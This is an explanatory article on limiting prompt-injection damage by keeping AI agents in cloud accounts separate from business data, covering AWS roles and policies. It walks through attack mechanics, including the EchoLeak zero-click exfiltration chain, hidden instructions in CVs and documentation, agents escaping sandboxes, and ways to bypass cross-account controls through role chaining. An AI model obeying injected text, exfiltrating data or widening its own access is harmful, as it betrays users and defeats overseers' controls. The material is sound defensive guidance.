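# Separating AI systems from business data with multiple cloud accounts to limit prompt injection damage

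## Prompt injection, AI agents and cloud accounts

Prompt injection is an attack on software built around a large language model. The attacker writes text that makes the model follow the attacker's instructions instead of the developer's or user's. If the model only answers questions, the damage may be limited to a wrong answer. But many companies now connect models to mailboxes, databases and internal documents, which gives an attacker who can steer the model's output some control over those too. No known defence stops prompt injection every time. Some defences therefore now focus on the systems around the model, particularly the separate cloud accounts that Amazon Web Services (AWS), Google Cloud and Microsoft Azure already let companies use to isolate their systems.

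### The agent loop

A language model on its own only returns text. An *AI agent* is a language model connected to tools, such as database queries or email, that it can call to carry out a task. In *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing*, Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues (2025) define an agent as a model that calls tools in a loop on behalf of a user who has described the task in ordinary language.

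This example uses an invented retailer whose support agent reads customers' emails, looks up their orders and drafts replies. The loop below follows *How tool use works*, a guide from Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models.

1. The retailer's application sends the model the conversation so far, together with a list of the available tools and the inputs each one accepts.
2. The model returns a structured request, for instance the tool name "look up order" and the order number 4471.
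3. The application reads the request and runs the query against the orders database.
4. The application adds the result to the conversation and sends the whole of it back to the model. Steps 2 to 4 repeat until the model returns a final answer or stops for some other reason.

Only step 3 happens outside the conversation. In that step, ordinary software, not the model, accesses the database under an identity with a set of permissions. If that identity is allowed to read the whole orders table, a single tool request can fetch all of it.

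Either the customer's software or the provider's may execute an AI agent's tools. According to AWS's *Use a tool to complete an Amazon Bedrock model response*, the customer's code usually executes the tool, but Bedrock, Amazon's service for running models, can also do so itself once the customer has registered a function for it. Anthropic runs certain tools, such as web search, on its own servers, and one request may trigger several searches before the customer's application receives anything. Anyone working out what an agent can do therefore needs to know who executes each tool and with whose permissions.

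An agent's access also depends on where it runs. AWS's *Why the location of your AI agent is a security decision* points out that an agent on an employee's laptop inherits everything the employee has there, including files, stored credentials and network access. In a cloud environment, the same agent has the permissions that an administrator assigned to that environment. AWS sells such environments, and a careless administrator can give a cloud agent far more access than any one employee has. Still, conventional software checks the permissions, and the result does not vary with the text the model has read.

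### Instructions and data in one stream

By the second pass through the loop, the model's input contains the developer's instructions, the customer's email and the database's reply in one run of text. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, David C compares this weakness with an older one, SQL injection, in which an attacker types database commands into a web form and the database runs them. Programmers can prevent SQL injection with a parameterised query, which sends the user's input to the database separately so that the database cannot treat it as a command. A language model has no separate input for data. It predicts the next token (a word or a piece of one) from all the text before it, wherever that text came from.

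Developers try to make models distinguish instructions from data. They train models to prioritize instructions over text in the data that resembles them, mark which passages are data, and run detectors over incoming text. David C accepts that these measures make attacks harder, but he describes them as an overlay on a technology that does not make the distinction itself, and he doubts there will ever be a complete fix.

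Security writers distinguish two forms of prompt injection by how the attacker's text reaches the model. In *direct* prompt injection, the attacker types instructions to the model, as when a shopper tells a retailer's chat agent to ignore its rules and approve a refund. In *indirect* prompt injection, the attacker puts the instructions into something the model will read later, such as an email, a document or a web page. David C gives the example of a job applicant who hides a line in a CV telling the recruiter's model to approve the candidate for interview. The applicant needs no access to the recruiter's system. Help Net Security's *Prompt injection tags along as GenAI enters daily government use* describes a demonstration in which a coding assistant read a documentation page containing hidden instructions, then sent code snippets and AWS key data to an outside address. An agent that follows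 injected instructions is *hijacked*.

Telling the model to ignore every instruction in the material it reads, the obvious defence against prompt injection, would prevent agents from doing much of what people want. Christodorescu and colleagues describe an agent that has to summarise an entry in a software project's issue tracker, finds that the entry depends on another one, and summarises both. The page's content changed the task in a way that helped the user. Agents also learn how to use tools by reading their documentation. An attack differs from these cases in where the new instruction came from and how far it shifts the task, and neither is easy to establish from the text alone.

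### EchoLeak

In January 2025, Aim Labs, the research arm of Aim Security, reported a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, the assistant built into Microsoft's office programs. Aim Labs named the flaw EchoLeak, and it is listed as CVE-2025-32711 in the public catalogue of software vulnerabilities.

The attacker sent an email, which anyone outside the company could have done. It contained no malware, only instructions written to look like business correspondence. According to *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025), nothing happened until the employee who received it asked Copilot an ordinary work question. Copilot answers such questions using retrieval-augmented generation, which means it searches the employee's material for relevant passages and adds them to the model's input. If the search picked up the attacker's email, its instructions entered the same input as the company's internal documents.

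Infosecurity Magazine's *Microsoft 365 Copilot* quotes the researchers' list of what Copilot could read: the employee's mailbox, OneDrive storage, Office files, internal SharePoint sites and Teams chat history. Copilot's permissions limited it to what that employee could open. The attack stayed within those permissions and made Copilot use its legitimate access for the attacker's purpose.

Copilot could not email the data out by itself, so the injected instructions made it write an answer containing a web address with the stolen information in it. The employee's own software contacted that address automatically while displaying the answer, so the theft required no click. Microsoft had restricted which sites the software could contact, but the researchers found a Microsoft service on the permitted list that would relay the request. Network engineers call traffic leaving an environment *egress*,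 and here it passed through a feature that nobody had built for sending data. In ShadowLeak, a related flaw in ChatGPT's Deep Research function, the request left from the provider's servers, according to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), so a company monitoring its own computers might never have noticed it.

Nobody is known to have used EchoLeak against a real victim. Microsoft fixed its service in May 2025, customers did not have to install anything, and public disclosure followed on 11 June. Microsoft rated the severity 9.3 out of 10, while the US National Vulnerability Database rated it 7.5. According to both, an attacker needed no privileges and no action from the user.

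EchoLeak was new mainly because the user did not have to click a link. Reddy and Gujral treat earlier prompt injection attacks as largely theoretical, but the software developer Willison (2025) saw EchoLeak as an extended version of a leak already found in a dozen products, all of which combined private data, exposure to an attacker's text and a way to send data out. Christodorescu and colleagues describe another Copilot flaw that leaked data in much the same way once the user clicked a link.

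*Breaking down 'EchoLeak', the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration* (Ravia, 2025), a report by the people who discovered the attack, says they knew of no administrator setting that could have blocked it. Microsoft hosts Copilot, so customers could not have moved it into a cloud account of their own. EchoLeak is therefore a good example of prompt injection, but it does not test account separation as a defence.

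### Accounts, roles and permissions

A *cloud account* is a container for cloud resources, such as databases, file stores and running programs, with its own permissions and billing. The retailer might keep its website in one account and its payroll in another. AWS describes the account as its basic security boundary. By default, nothing in one account can access anything in another, and a customer must explicitly allow data to be shared between them. The nearest equivalent is a project on Google Cloud and a subscription on Azure.

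Software acts within and between accounts by taking on, or "assuming" in AWS's terms, a *role*, which is an identity with a defined set of permissions. The retailer could create a role called "order-reader" for the support agent's software to assume whenever it needs to look something up. Unlike an employee's login, a role has no password or permanent key, according to AWS's *IAM roles* (IAM stands for identity and access management). Software that assumes a role receives a *temporary credential*, a set of digital keys that expires. On AWS the session can last up to 12 hours, or at most one hour if the software used one role to get into another. If a one-hour order-reader session begins at 8:30 a.m. and someone steals the credential at 9:00, they can use it until 9:30.

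A *policy* is a written rule about permissions, and an AWS role has two kinds. The permissions policy lists what the role may do and to which resources. For example, order-reader may read the orders table. The trust policy lists who may assume the role, which here includes the support agent's software but not the marketing department's. The trust policy can also list software in another account, and AWS calls roles the primary way to grant access across accounts.

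*Least privilege* is the rule that an identity gets only the permissions its task needs. Christodorescu and colleagues give the example of a user who tells a browser agent to comment on issue 745 in GitLab, a site where programmers track their work. Under least privilege, the agent may open that issue and write in its comment box, but may touch nothing else in GitLab or in the user's browser session. When the user next asks for a summary of the issue, the right permissions change.

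The *reach* of a hijacked AI system is all the data it can access and all the actions it can take, directly or through other systems. Security writers often call this the blast radius. David C suggests estimating it by imagining the worst that could happen if the attacker had the agent's tools. If the retailer's agent can read every order and send email to any address, its reach includes mailing the complete order history to a stranger. In EchoLeak, by Ravia's account, the data within reach was whatever had entered the model's input: the chat history, the documents Copilot had fetched, and details such as the names of the user and the organisation.

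A *confused deputy* is a program tricked into using its authority for someone who lacks it. The idea is older than language models, and AWS's *The confused deputy problem* illustrates it with a fictional firm, Example Corp, that monitors cloud spending for many customers. Each customer creates a role in its own account for Example Corp to assume. A dishonest customer guesses the name of another customer's role and submits it as its own. Example Corp is allowed to assume that role, so it accesses the other customer's account on the dishonest customer's behalf.

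Example Corp can close this gap by giving each customer a unique identifier and attaching it to every request it makes for that customer. The honest customer's trust policy then refuses requests that carry a different identifier. David C argues that a language model is a confused deputy by nature and that no comparable fix exists for it. He reasons that a trust policy can compare two identifiers, but a model receives a single stream of text with no reliable marker of whose instruction it is processing. In EchoLeak, Copilot was such a deputy because it had permission to open the employee's files and the attacker did not.

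### The design in outline

The retailer runs the support agent and the software that executes its tool calls in one cloud account. The orders database, customer records and payroll sit in other accounts, which by default refuse requests from the agent's account. Where a task needs business data, the team that owns the data creates a role with a narrow permissions policy and names the agent's software in the role's trust policy, so the agent can read the orders table but cannot access payroll. Another account holds the *audit logs*, which record who did what to which resource and when, and the agent's account has no permission to change them. These measures predate AI agents. AWS already advises customers to keep data stores in a separate account to limit how many people can access them, and its logging service, CloudTrail, can write its records to storage in a different account from the one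 it monitors.

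## Why limit what a hijacked AI system can reach

The argument for keeping critical data away from an agent has four steps.

1. Nobody can reliably prevent prompt injection.
2. A hijacked agent acts with the permissions its operator gave it.
3. Those permissions therefore set a ceiling on the damage.
4. Ordinary software outside the model should enforce the permissions, because an attacker's text cannot change them there.

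Most of the disagreement is about prevention, where the evidence changed a good deal during 2026.

### How often injection succeeds

In October 2025, Nasr and colleagues' *The Attacker Moves Second* tested 12 defences against attackers who studied each one and adapted to it. McKerchar reports in *Inside the lethal trifecta*, an article for the security company Sophos, that the human attackers got past every defence. He concludes that replaying a fixed list of known attacks reveals little about a defence. In December, OpenAI admitted that prompt injection may never be fully solved, according to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*. David C expressed doubts about a complete fix the same month in a post for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre.

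In early 2026, Gray Swan, a company that tests AI models by attacking them, ran a public contest to hijack AI agents without the user noticing. Dziemian (2026) reports in *Your AI Agent Can Be Compromised. You'd Never Know* that 464 participants made more than 272,000 attacks on 13 models, and that every model was hijacked at least once.

The best models have since become much harder to hijack. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 5 (the safety report published with the model) includes a Gray Swan test of indirect injection. Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026) quotes success rates of 0.2% for a single attempt and 2.0% for an attacker with 15 attempts. The rates for the earlier Opus 4.8 were 0.5% and 5.5%.

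Two sets of results from late 2026 cover newer models. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* reports Gray Swan's December figures. PromptArmor's November benchmark, *FrontierBreach*, hides attacks in long office tasks, such as analysing a bond portfolio and recommending a trading strategy.

| Test of indirect injection | Attempts | Lowest success rate | Some other models |
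|---|---|---|---|
| Gray Swan, July 2026, quoted by Schneier on Security | 15 | Claude Opus 5: 2.0% | Muse Spark: 16.5%; GPT-5.6 Sol: 20.0% |
| Gray Swan, December 2026, relayed by iAfrica | 15 | Gemini 4 Argon: 2.3% | Gemini 4 Carbon: 2.5%; Nemotron 3.5 Super VL: 94.3% |
| PromptArmor, November 2026 | 5 | Gemini 4 Carbon: 2.4% | GPT-6 Astra: 7.6%; Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5: 10.0%; Grok 4.5: 91.4% |

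Opus 5 appears in the table twice, at 2.0% with 15 attempts and at 10.0% with five. The tasks and attacks differ, and PromptArmor bases its attacks on ones its researchers found in real products. PromptArmor also sells AI security services, so it benefits from high figures. Its margins of error are wide enough (plus or minus 2.2 points for Gemini 4 Carbon) that the order of the top few models means little. The gap between the best and worst models is far too large to be explained by PromptArmor's commercial interest or the margins of error.

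OpenAI's own figures are in the same range. According to *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense* (Cross, 2026), OpenAI reported in October that GPT-6 Sol had 99.99% robustness against direct injection and 97.13% against indirect injection. If robustness means the share of attacks resisted, about one indirect attack in 35 worked.

Results also depend on what the agent is doing and on any safeguards the developer runs around the model. VentureBeat reports that an adaptive attack on Opus 4.8 in a coding environment succeeded on 7.03% of single attempts without safeguards and 2.09% with them. Results varied more for Opus 4.6, released in February 2026. According to VentureBeat's reading of the system card, it withstood all 200 attempts in a restricted coding environment. When it operated a computer through the screen, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time without safeguards.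 By the 200th attempt, the attacker had succeeded in 78.6% of cases without safeguards and 57.1% with them.

### What a low rate means over many attempts

Suppose each attempt succeeds with probability *p*. It fails with probability 1 − *p*, and *n* independent attempts all fail with probability (1 − *p*)^*n*. The chance of at least one success is therefore:

1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*

With *p* = 0.1% and *n* = 1,000, the chance that at least one attempt succeeds is 63%. A model ten times as robust, with *p* = 0.01%, lowers this to 9.5%. Getting below 1% would require a model that fails only about once in 100,000 attempts. Emails cost almost nothing to send and the retailer's support agent reads all of them, so an attacker could plausibly make a thousand attempts unless someone noticed and blocked the sender.

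The formula assumes that attempts are independent, and real ones are not. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports that attacks on that model succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63% with a hundred. Starting from 4.7%, the formula predicts about 38% with ten and 99% with a hundred. The real rate rises more slowly because attempts resemble one another. A model that ignored one message will probably ignore a close copy, and some tasks may give the attacker no usable opening. Zorz (2026) warns in *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* that a large number of successful attacks can likewise be one attack repeated.

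Other departures from independence favour the attacker. Someone who can rent the same model can practise in private and send only the message that worked. Skill also matters. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* reports that only 1,179 of 4,508 participants broke any model in a November 2026 contest, which covered several kinds of attack besides injection. Zou, in *Current State of AI Agent Security*, found that 15–50% of the attacks in an earlier Gray Swan contest also worked on other models, so one discovery can endanger many companies at once.

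An average over many attackers can be a poor guide to what one good attacker will achieve. Heaton (2026), in *The safety number that was zero until someone tried*, describes a commissioned test of Anthropic's coding agent in which attacks had a 0.00% success rate. Heaton reports that an outside researcher's targeted attack then worked roughly 60 to 80% of the time on a small sample.

### The damage within reach

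A hijacked agent's tool requests still run under the same role as before, so the attacker gets whatever that role allows.

Permissions limit the damage, but one role's policy rarely describes the whole limit. That limit depends on everything the agent can reach, directly or indirectly, which is harder to establish than a list of permissions. An agent may find a password in a file and use it. It may also escape through a flaw in the software that confines it. McKerchar notes several escapes from sandboxes (restricted environments for running programs), some of them by agents that could not finish their task inside. The agent's output may also reach a person or another agent with wider permissions. If the support agent writes a note asking the finance team to change a supplier's bank details, and someone does so, the money is sent under the finance team's permissions.

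With that qualification, a company can write its expected loss over some period as a product:

expected loss = chance of a hijack × damage within reach

In an invented example, the retailer's support agent can read everything the company holds, and losing all of it would cost £10 million. With the 63% chance of a hijack over the year worked out above, the expected loss is £6.3 million. The retailer then moves payroll and most customer records into accounts that the agent cannot enter, which reduces the possible damage to £500,000 and the expected loss to £315,000. The chance of a hijack is still 63%, because the same model is reading the same emails.

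The retailer could instead have bought a model ten times as robust. With a 9.5% chance of a hijack, its expected loss would have been £950,000, or £47,500 if it had also separated the AI system from its business data. These figures are rough because they count only one hijack and assume that the attacker takes everything available. They also don't show that separation prevents a £10 million loss as long as the boundary holds, whereas a more robust model only makes that loss less likely. This difference matters to a company that could not survive losing £10 million.

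In practice, an administrator can read most of an agent's permissions from its configuration, but can only estimate the chance of a hijack from tests, whose results for the same model differ by a factor of five.

### The lethal trifecta and the Rule of Two

Willison calls the combination behind EchoLeak and similar leaks the *lethal trifecta*: access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and the ability to communicate externally. Removing any one stops the theft, because the attacker then has nothing to steal, no way to give instructions or no way to receive the data.

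Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* extends the idea beyond theft. As McKerchar summarises it, an agent should do at most two of the following: process untrusted inputs, access sensitive systems, and change state externally. Changing state means altering something outside the agent, for example by issuing a refund or deleting a file. The Rule of Two therefore covers an attack that makes the retailer's agent wipe the orders table, which the trifecta does not describe because the attacker steals nothing and needs no channel to receive data.

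If the retailer lets its support agent send replies as well as draft them, the agent meets every condition of the trifecta. It reads emails from strangers, looks up private orders and writes to outside addresses. Separate accounts reduce only the agent's access to private data. It can no longer reach payroll, but it can still look up the orders it needs for its work. It also still receives customers' emails, and an account boundary alone does not stop it from sending replies. The agent therefore still meets all three conditions, but with access to much less data.

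Removing the trifecta altogether is difficult because the three conditions nearly describe a useful assistant. McKerchar observes that people want agents to read their data, understand outside material and take action, and that pilot projects have failed after companies constrained an agent too tightly. Help Net Security's *Your AI agent’s system prompt is not a security control* suggests dividing the work instead, so that no single component has all three capabilities. It reports guidance from specialists at AWS and the SANS Institute, a security training organisation.

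### Why the controls belong outside the model

A rule in the *system prompt*, the standing instructions that a developer gives a model, may not limit the retailer's agent. The model would receive "Only look up orders belonging to the customer who wrote to us" in the same input as the attacker's email, and might follow either. The cloud provider's software compares only the role, the action and the resource with the permissions policy, so the wording of the email does not affect its decision.

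AWS has made this the centre of its public advice. In January 2026 the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the US standards agency NIST, asked industry how to secure agents. AWS's *Four security principles for agentic AI systems* summarises the company's answer:

1. Apply secure development practices to every component, including the model and its prompts, and test again whenever one of them changes.
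2. Keep the traditional security controls. Agents make excessive privileges more dangerous by acting faster and at greater scale than people.
3. Put deterministic controls outside the agent. A deterministic control gives the same answer to the same request every time.
4. Give an agent more autonomy only as its record justifies it, with people deciding on high-consequence actions at the start.

AWS considers using outside controls the most important of the four architectural principles. It calls the full set of these controls a "security box", and every exchange between the agent and the outside world must pass through it. The box determines which tools the agent can use, what it can do with them and what data it can reach. AWS reasons that a developer can tell a language model to respect a boundary, but the model cannot reliably enforce it.

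AWS sells such controls, and the same article presents Amazon Bedrock AgentCore, AWS's platform for running agents, as an implementation of the advice. The guidance that Help Net Security reports is more specific, but it is not independent support because AWS staff helped write it. On the principle that "the model is never the control," it recommends applying the user's own access rights when fetching data, before anything reaches the model, and refusing any tool call that no rule expressly allows.

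The reasoning does not depend on AWS's authority, but AWS's claim that manipulating the model cannot bypass these controls is true only if the agent cannot change the controls. If the agent's role can edit policies, an attacker can tell the agent to grant itself more access, and the provider's software will correctly carry out the request. McKerchar therefore wants a person to approve any change to an agent's tools, credentials or network rules.

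NCC Group, a security consultancy, reaches a similar conclusion from the failures its testers found while attacking dozens of AI applications. It argues that a company cannot securely expose a model to untrusted data and also trust that model's output. In its view, companies that try to fix injection inside the model are working on the wrong problem and should instead divide the application according to how much they trust the data in each part.

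NCC Group's simplest design uses two instances of a model. For example, a shopper might ask a store's assistant to summarise a product's reviews, one of which contains hidden instructions to buy the product. The instance that talks to the shopper can make purchases, so the application never shows it the reviews. Ordinary code passes them to a second instance that has no access to sensitive functions, then returns its summary to the shopper. The hidden instructions can still spoil the summary, but the instance that reads them has no way to make a purchase.

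The summary is untrusted text, so the code must also keep it from the instance that can make purchases. If that instance needs something from the reviews, the code can pass it in a form that can't contain instructions, such as a whole number, so the worst result is a wrong number. The retailer could use the same method for customers' emails. One model would read them in an account with no access to business data and return only an order number. Code would check the number's format before a program in another account looked up the order. Code would also need to check that the order belonged to the sender, because an attacker can supply someone else's valid order number.

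AWS and NCC Group disagree about what could enforce the limits in future. AWS expects that specialised AI agents could eventually replace some of the fixed rules, because they could judge a situation in more detail than an administrator writing rules in advance. NCC Group says developers should never use a language model to validate another model's output, since the same injection can manipulate both. Given how often prompt injection currently succeeds, NCC Group has the better case wherever a model would be the only check. Its objection is weaker for a supervising model that can only refuse requests, because hijacking that model would leave the fixed limits in place.

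### Whether better models make separation unnecessary

Models are getting better at resisting prompt injection, which is the best reason to doubt that companies need separate accounts. The Decoder reports that no attack succeeded in 129 scenarios when Anthropic tested Opus 5 as a browser agent. On Gray Swan's test, the attack success rate within 15 attempts fell by almost two-thirds between Opus 4.8 and Opus 5. If the chance of a hijack keeps shrinking at that pace, the expected loss shrinks with it, and at some point another account costs more than it saves.

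Zero successes in 129 scenarios is still compatible, at 95% confidence, with a true success rate of up to about 2.3%. This follows from a standard statistical rule that puts the upper limit at about 3/*n* when *n* independent trials produce no successes. Even that limit applies only to attacks like the ones tested, and attackers keep inventing others. Zico Kolter, Gray Swan's co-founder, told reporters that attackers now use long, code-like passages that models mistake for genuine instructions, according to iAfrica. In August, Willison (2026) described a paper in which researchers hid instructions in a model's record of its own reasoning, which models seem especially likely to follow. More training may not keep up with new attacks. Zorz reports that training agents on more injection attacks left them easier to hijack.

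A company may also not be running the most robust model. It might choose an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run, to save money or keep its data in-house. Attackers succeeded against one such model, Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL, 94.3% of the time within 15 attempts. A developer can replace the model behind an agent in an afternoon, but the permissions in the data accounts stay the same. Those permissions also limit the damage when an agent makes a mistake without an attacker involved.

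Separation isn't worthwhile for every agent. An agent that answers questions about a shop's opening hours from a public web page can do almost no damage if hijacked. For an agent that can reach payroll or a complete customer database, a defense with a 2% attack success rate within 15 attempts is still far too weak to be the only protection.

### Harm through permitted access

An agent needs some access to do its job, and a hijacked agent can misuse that access without crossing any boundary. McKerchar notes that sandboxes don't prevent abuse of the tools and credentials an agent legitimately holds. Separate accounts don't prevent it either. A hijacked support agent that emails customer orders to a stranger passes every permission check. An attacker can also exploit an approved destination, such as the Microsoft service in EchoLeak.

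This objection is correct, and it limits what a company can claim for separate accounts. They protect the data that the agent has no permission to use. How much of the remaining data a hijack exposes depends on how narrowly the company defines the agent's permission. Suppose the retailer's orders table holds two million orders, and compare two designs with the same account boundary. A role that can read the whole table exposes all the orders to one hijack. A tool that returns only the orders of the customer whose email the agent is answering exposes perhaps a dozen, provided that ordinary software, not the model, establishes who that customer is.

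Some permitted actions, such as large refunds, can do harm even one at a time. AWS recommends that the agent propose these actions and a person decide whether to approve them. It also warns against requiring approval for everything, because reviewers who get constant requests start approving them by reflex. The retailer might let its agent send routine delivery updates without approval but hold refunds above £100 for a member of staff. That person should see the customer's order record as well as the agent's explanation, since a hijacked agent may have written the explanation to serve the attacker.

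## How the boundary between cloud accounts works

AWS's *SRA building blocks*, a guide to arranging accounts, describes the separation between accounts as a strong logical boundary. "Logical" means software enforces it. Two accounts may share a data centre and even machines, and only a check that AWS runs on every request keeps the retailer's support agent out of payroll.

### One request between two accounts

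Suppose the support agent's software runs in the AI account under a role called "support-agent". It needs a file of recent orders, which is stored in the orders account in a *bucket*, a container for files in Amazon's storage service, S3. Two policies can grant access to the file. One is the role's permissions policy, which AWS classes as an *identity-based policy*. The other is the bucket's *resource-based policy*, which lists who may use the bucket and how.

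AWS evaluates a cross-account request once in the caller's account and once in the account that owns the resource, and allows it only if both evaluations end in "Allow" (AWS, *Cross-account policy evaluation logic*). The steps below apply this rule to the order of checks that AWS (2025) gives for a single account.

1. AWS authenticates the caller and collects the facts of the request, such as the role, its account, the action and the bucket.
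2. In the AI account, AWS searches every policy that applies to the role for a Deny statement matching the request. If it finds one, it refuses the request.
3. If there is no Deny, AWS looks for permission. Any organisation policy that caps the role must allow the action, and so must the role's identity-based policy. An administrator may also have set a *permissions boundary*, which caps one role, or a *session policy*, which caps one session. If so, those must allow the action too.
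4. In the orders account, AWS searches the bucket's policy and any organisation policy that caps the bucket for a matching Deny.
5. If there is none, the bucket's policy must allow support-agent to read the file.
6. If both accounts allow the request, the software receives the file.

AWS refuses any request that no policy allows. AWS calls this an *implicit deny*, and an administrator can lift it by adding permission in the right place. A Deny statement creates an *explicit deny*, which no permission elsewhere can override.

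AWS illustrates the difference with a developer called Carlos, who tries to save a file to a bucket of logs in another account. The request fails because his role's policy contains a Deny for any bucket with "log" in its name. It would fail even without the Deny, because no policy in the other account gives him access to that bucket.

Companies run into the two-sided rule by accident often enough that AWS has written a troubleshooting guide about it. *How do I troubleshoot Access Denied errors* covers a bucket whose policy gives another account full access, while people in that account still can't open the files. The first cause AWS lists is that those people's own policies don't grant access to the bucket.

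### Union and intersection

Within a single account the rule is weaker. Let *I* be the set of actions that the caller's identity-based policies allow, *R* the set that the resource's policy allows to that caller, and *D* the set that any applicable policy explicitly denies. Leaving other limits aside, the caller may perform:

- in the same account: (*I* ∪ *R*) − *D*
- across two accounts: (*I* ∩ *R*) − *D*

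The union, *I* ∪ *R*, contains every action that either policy allows, while the intersection, *I* ∩ *R*, contains only the actions that both allow. AWS's *Policy evaluation for requests within a single account* confirms the first formula, stating that AWS allows a request even if only one of the two policies allows it.

On his second attempt, Carlos saves his file to a production bucket in the other account, and this time it works. His role's policy allows every action on the files in that bucket, including deletion, but the bucket's policy only lets his role read, write, replicate and restore them. Carlos can therefore add files but not delete them. If the role and the bucket had been in the same account, his role's policy alone would have let him delete everything in the bucket.

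If the retailer's agent and payroll share an account, one careless grant on either side is enough to expose payroll, whereas separate accounts require a mistake in each. That protection shrinks when the same person writes both policies, or when the agent's role has a policy allowing it to read any bucket anywhere. With such a policy in place, a mistake in the payroll account is enough. AWS's *Cross account resource access in IAM* (2025) warns that a role with full access to all resources automatically gains access to whatever other accounts later share with its account.

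IAM roles and encryption keys in AWS's Key Management Service (KMS) are stricter than the same-account formula suggests. AWS requires the resource-based policy, which for a role is its trust policy, to allow access even when the caller is in the same account. For keys, this requirement can protect less than it appears to, because the default key policy lets the account's identity-based policies grant access. The data team has to write a narrower key policy to get the extra protection.

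The data team can also use an encryption key to block access from other accounts. A caller in another account can use the key only if both the key's policy and the caller's own account allow it (AWS, *Allowing users in other accounts to use a KMS key*, 2026). If the retailer encrypts the payroll files with its own key and never lets the AI account use that key, a mistaken bucket policy won't expose their contents to that account.

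### Entering through a role

In the design outlined earlier, the agent's software instead reaches the data by assuming order-reader, a role in the orders account. This takes two requests, and AWS treats the two differently.

In the first, support-agent requests the order-reader role. Because the two roles are in different accounts, support-agent's policy must allow it to assume order-reader, and order-reader's trust policy must allow support-agent to assume it. An example trust policy from AWS allows only one named role from one named account. If the data team names the whole AI account instead, that account's administrator can give this access to any role in it.

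In the second request, the software uses its new temporary credential to read the orders. The caller is now order-reader, which belongs to the orders account, so the same-account rule applies. According to AWS's *Permissions for AssumeRole, AssumeRoleWithSAML, and AssumeRoleWithWebIdentity*, AWS no longer evaluates the original caller's policies, so a Deny that the retailer attached to support-agent doesn't affect what the software does as order-reader. If another bucket in the orders account has a policy that allows every caller in the company, order-reader can use that bucket even though its own permissions policy doesn't list it.

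AWS also notes that software gives up its original permissions while it uses an assumed role. With a bucket policy, the caller keeps its own permissions, which makes copying files between accounts easier. The restriction on assumed roles does little to stop a hijacked agent, because the software can keep both sets of credentials and alternate between them. It can read orders with the assumed role and save them in the AI account with its original credentials.

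Mistakes in trust policies are apparently common. Token Security's *Secure cross account access is tricky* describes misconceptions that the company says it sees repeatedly and that open paths from less secure accounts into more sensitive ones. The company sells products in this field and gives no count, but the mechanism follows directly from AWS's rules. The AI account counts as less secure here because strangers can send text to the software running in it.

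### Organisation policies

The policies so far belong to individual accounts, and each account's administrators can change them. An *organisation policy* sits above the accounts and caps what their own policies can permit. On AWS, a company groups its accounts into an organisation run from one *management account*. The others are *member accounts*. AWS has two main kinds of organisation policy for access:

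- A *service control policy* (SCP) caps what the identities in a member account may do.
- A *resource control policy* (RCP) caps what anyone may do to the resources in a member account.

Neither grants anything. AWS's *Service control policies (SCPs)* gives the case of a user whose SCPs allow every action but who has no permissions of their own. That user has no access at all. Write *S* for the actions that the SCPs on the caller's account allow and *C* for those that the RCPs on the resource's account allow. The cross-account formula becomes:

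(*I* ∩ *R* ∩ *S* ∩ *C*) − *D*

In practice *C* contains every action, because AWS attaches a permanent policy that allows everything and AWS's *RCP syntax* lets customers write only Deny statements. An RCP therefore works by adding to *D*.

An SCP on the payroll account would not keep outside callers away from payroll, because it caps only that account's own identities. An RCP on the payroll account does, whether the caller belongs to the organisation or not. The following RCP, which the retailer would attach to the payroll account, refuses requests from an AI account numbered 111111111111:

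```
{
  "Version": "2012-10-17",
  "Statement": [{
    "Effect": "Deny",
    "Principal": "*",
    "Action": ["s3:*", "sts:AssumeRole"],
    "Resource": "*",
    "Condition": {
      "StringEquals": {
        "aws:PrincipalAccount": "111111111111"
      }
    }
  }]
}
```

AWS requires the "Principal" line to cover every caller, so the condition limits the refusal to callers from the AI account. The "Action" line covers all use of S3, where the payroll files are, and assuming roles. If it left out role assumption, the agent's software could assume a role inside the payroll account, and AWS would then treat it as a local caller, which the condition doesn't match.

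The example policy can still be bypassed. If the agent's software assumes a role in the orders account, and that role may assume another in the payroll account, the second request comes from the orders account and the condition doesn't apply. A safer policy, of a form AWS provides, refuses everyone except callers from the payroll account. However, it also blocks legitimate callers, such as a backup system in another account or AWS's own logging service, until someone writes exceptions for them. AWS warns in *Resource control policy examples* that policies of this kind can block services unintentionally, and it advises testing them on a few accounts before applying them widely.

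RCPs also cover only some AWS services. AWS's *Resource control policies (RCPs)* lists 25, including S3, encryption keys and the DynamoDB database, but not Amazon's managed relational databases. Coverage has grown from five services at launch in November 2024, and Native's *AWS RCP Support by Service* listed 44 entries in August 2026. Neither SCPs nor RCPs restrict *service-linked roles*, which AWS's own services use to act on a customer's behalf.

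An organisation's policies no longer apply to an account that leaves it. AWS's *Best practices for the management account* therefore recommends an SCP that stops member accounts from leaving or closing themselves. AWS attaches this SCP automatically to organisations created through its web console after 10 July 2026. Customers have to add it themselves to older organisations and to those created with other tools.

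### Google Cloud and Azure

In Google Cloud, access between projects needs approval only from the side that owns the resource. An administrator grants access with an *allow policy* on the resource, or on the project, folder or organisation that contains it. The policy can name a service account (an identity for software) from any other project. If the payroll team at the retailer mistakenly gives the support agent's service account permission to read a bucket, the agent can read it.

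Google offers two kinds of policy that limit access granted elsewhere. A *deny policy* removes permissions from named identities, much as an explicit deny does on AWS. A *principal access boundary policy* applies on the caller's side and limits which resources a set of identities can use at all. A company has to set these up, whereas AWS requires permission on the caller's side by default.

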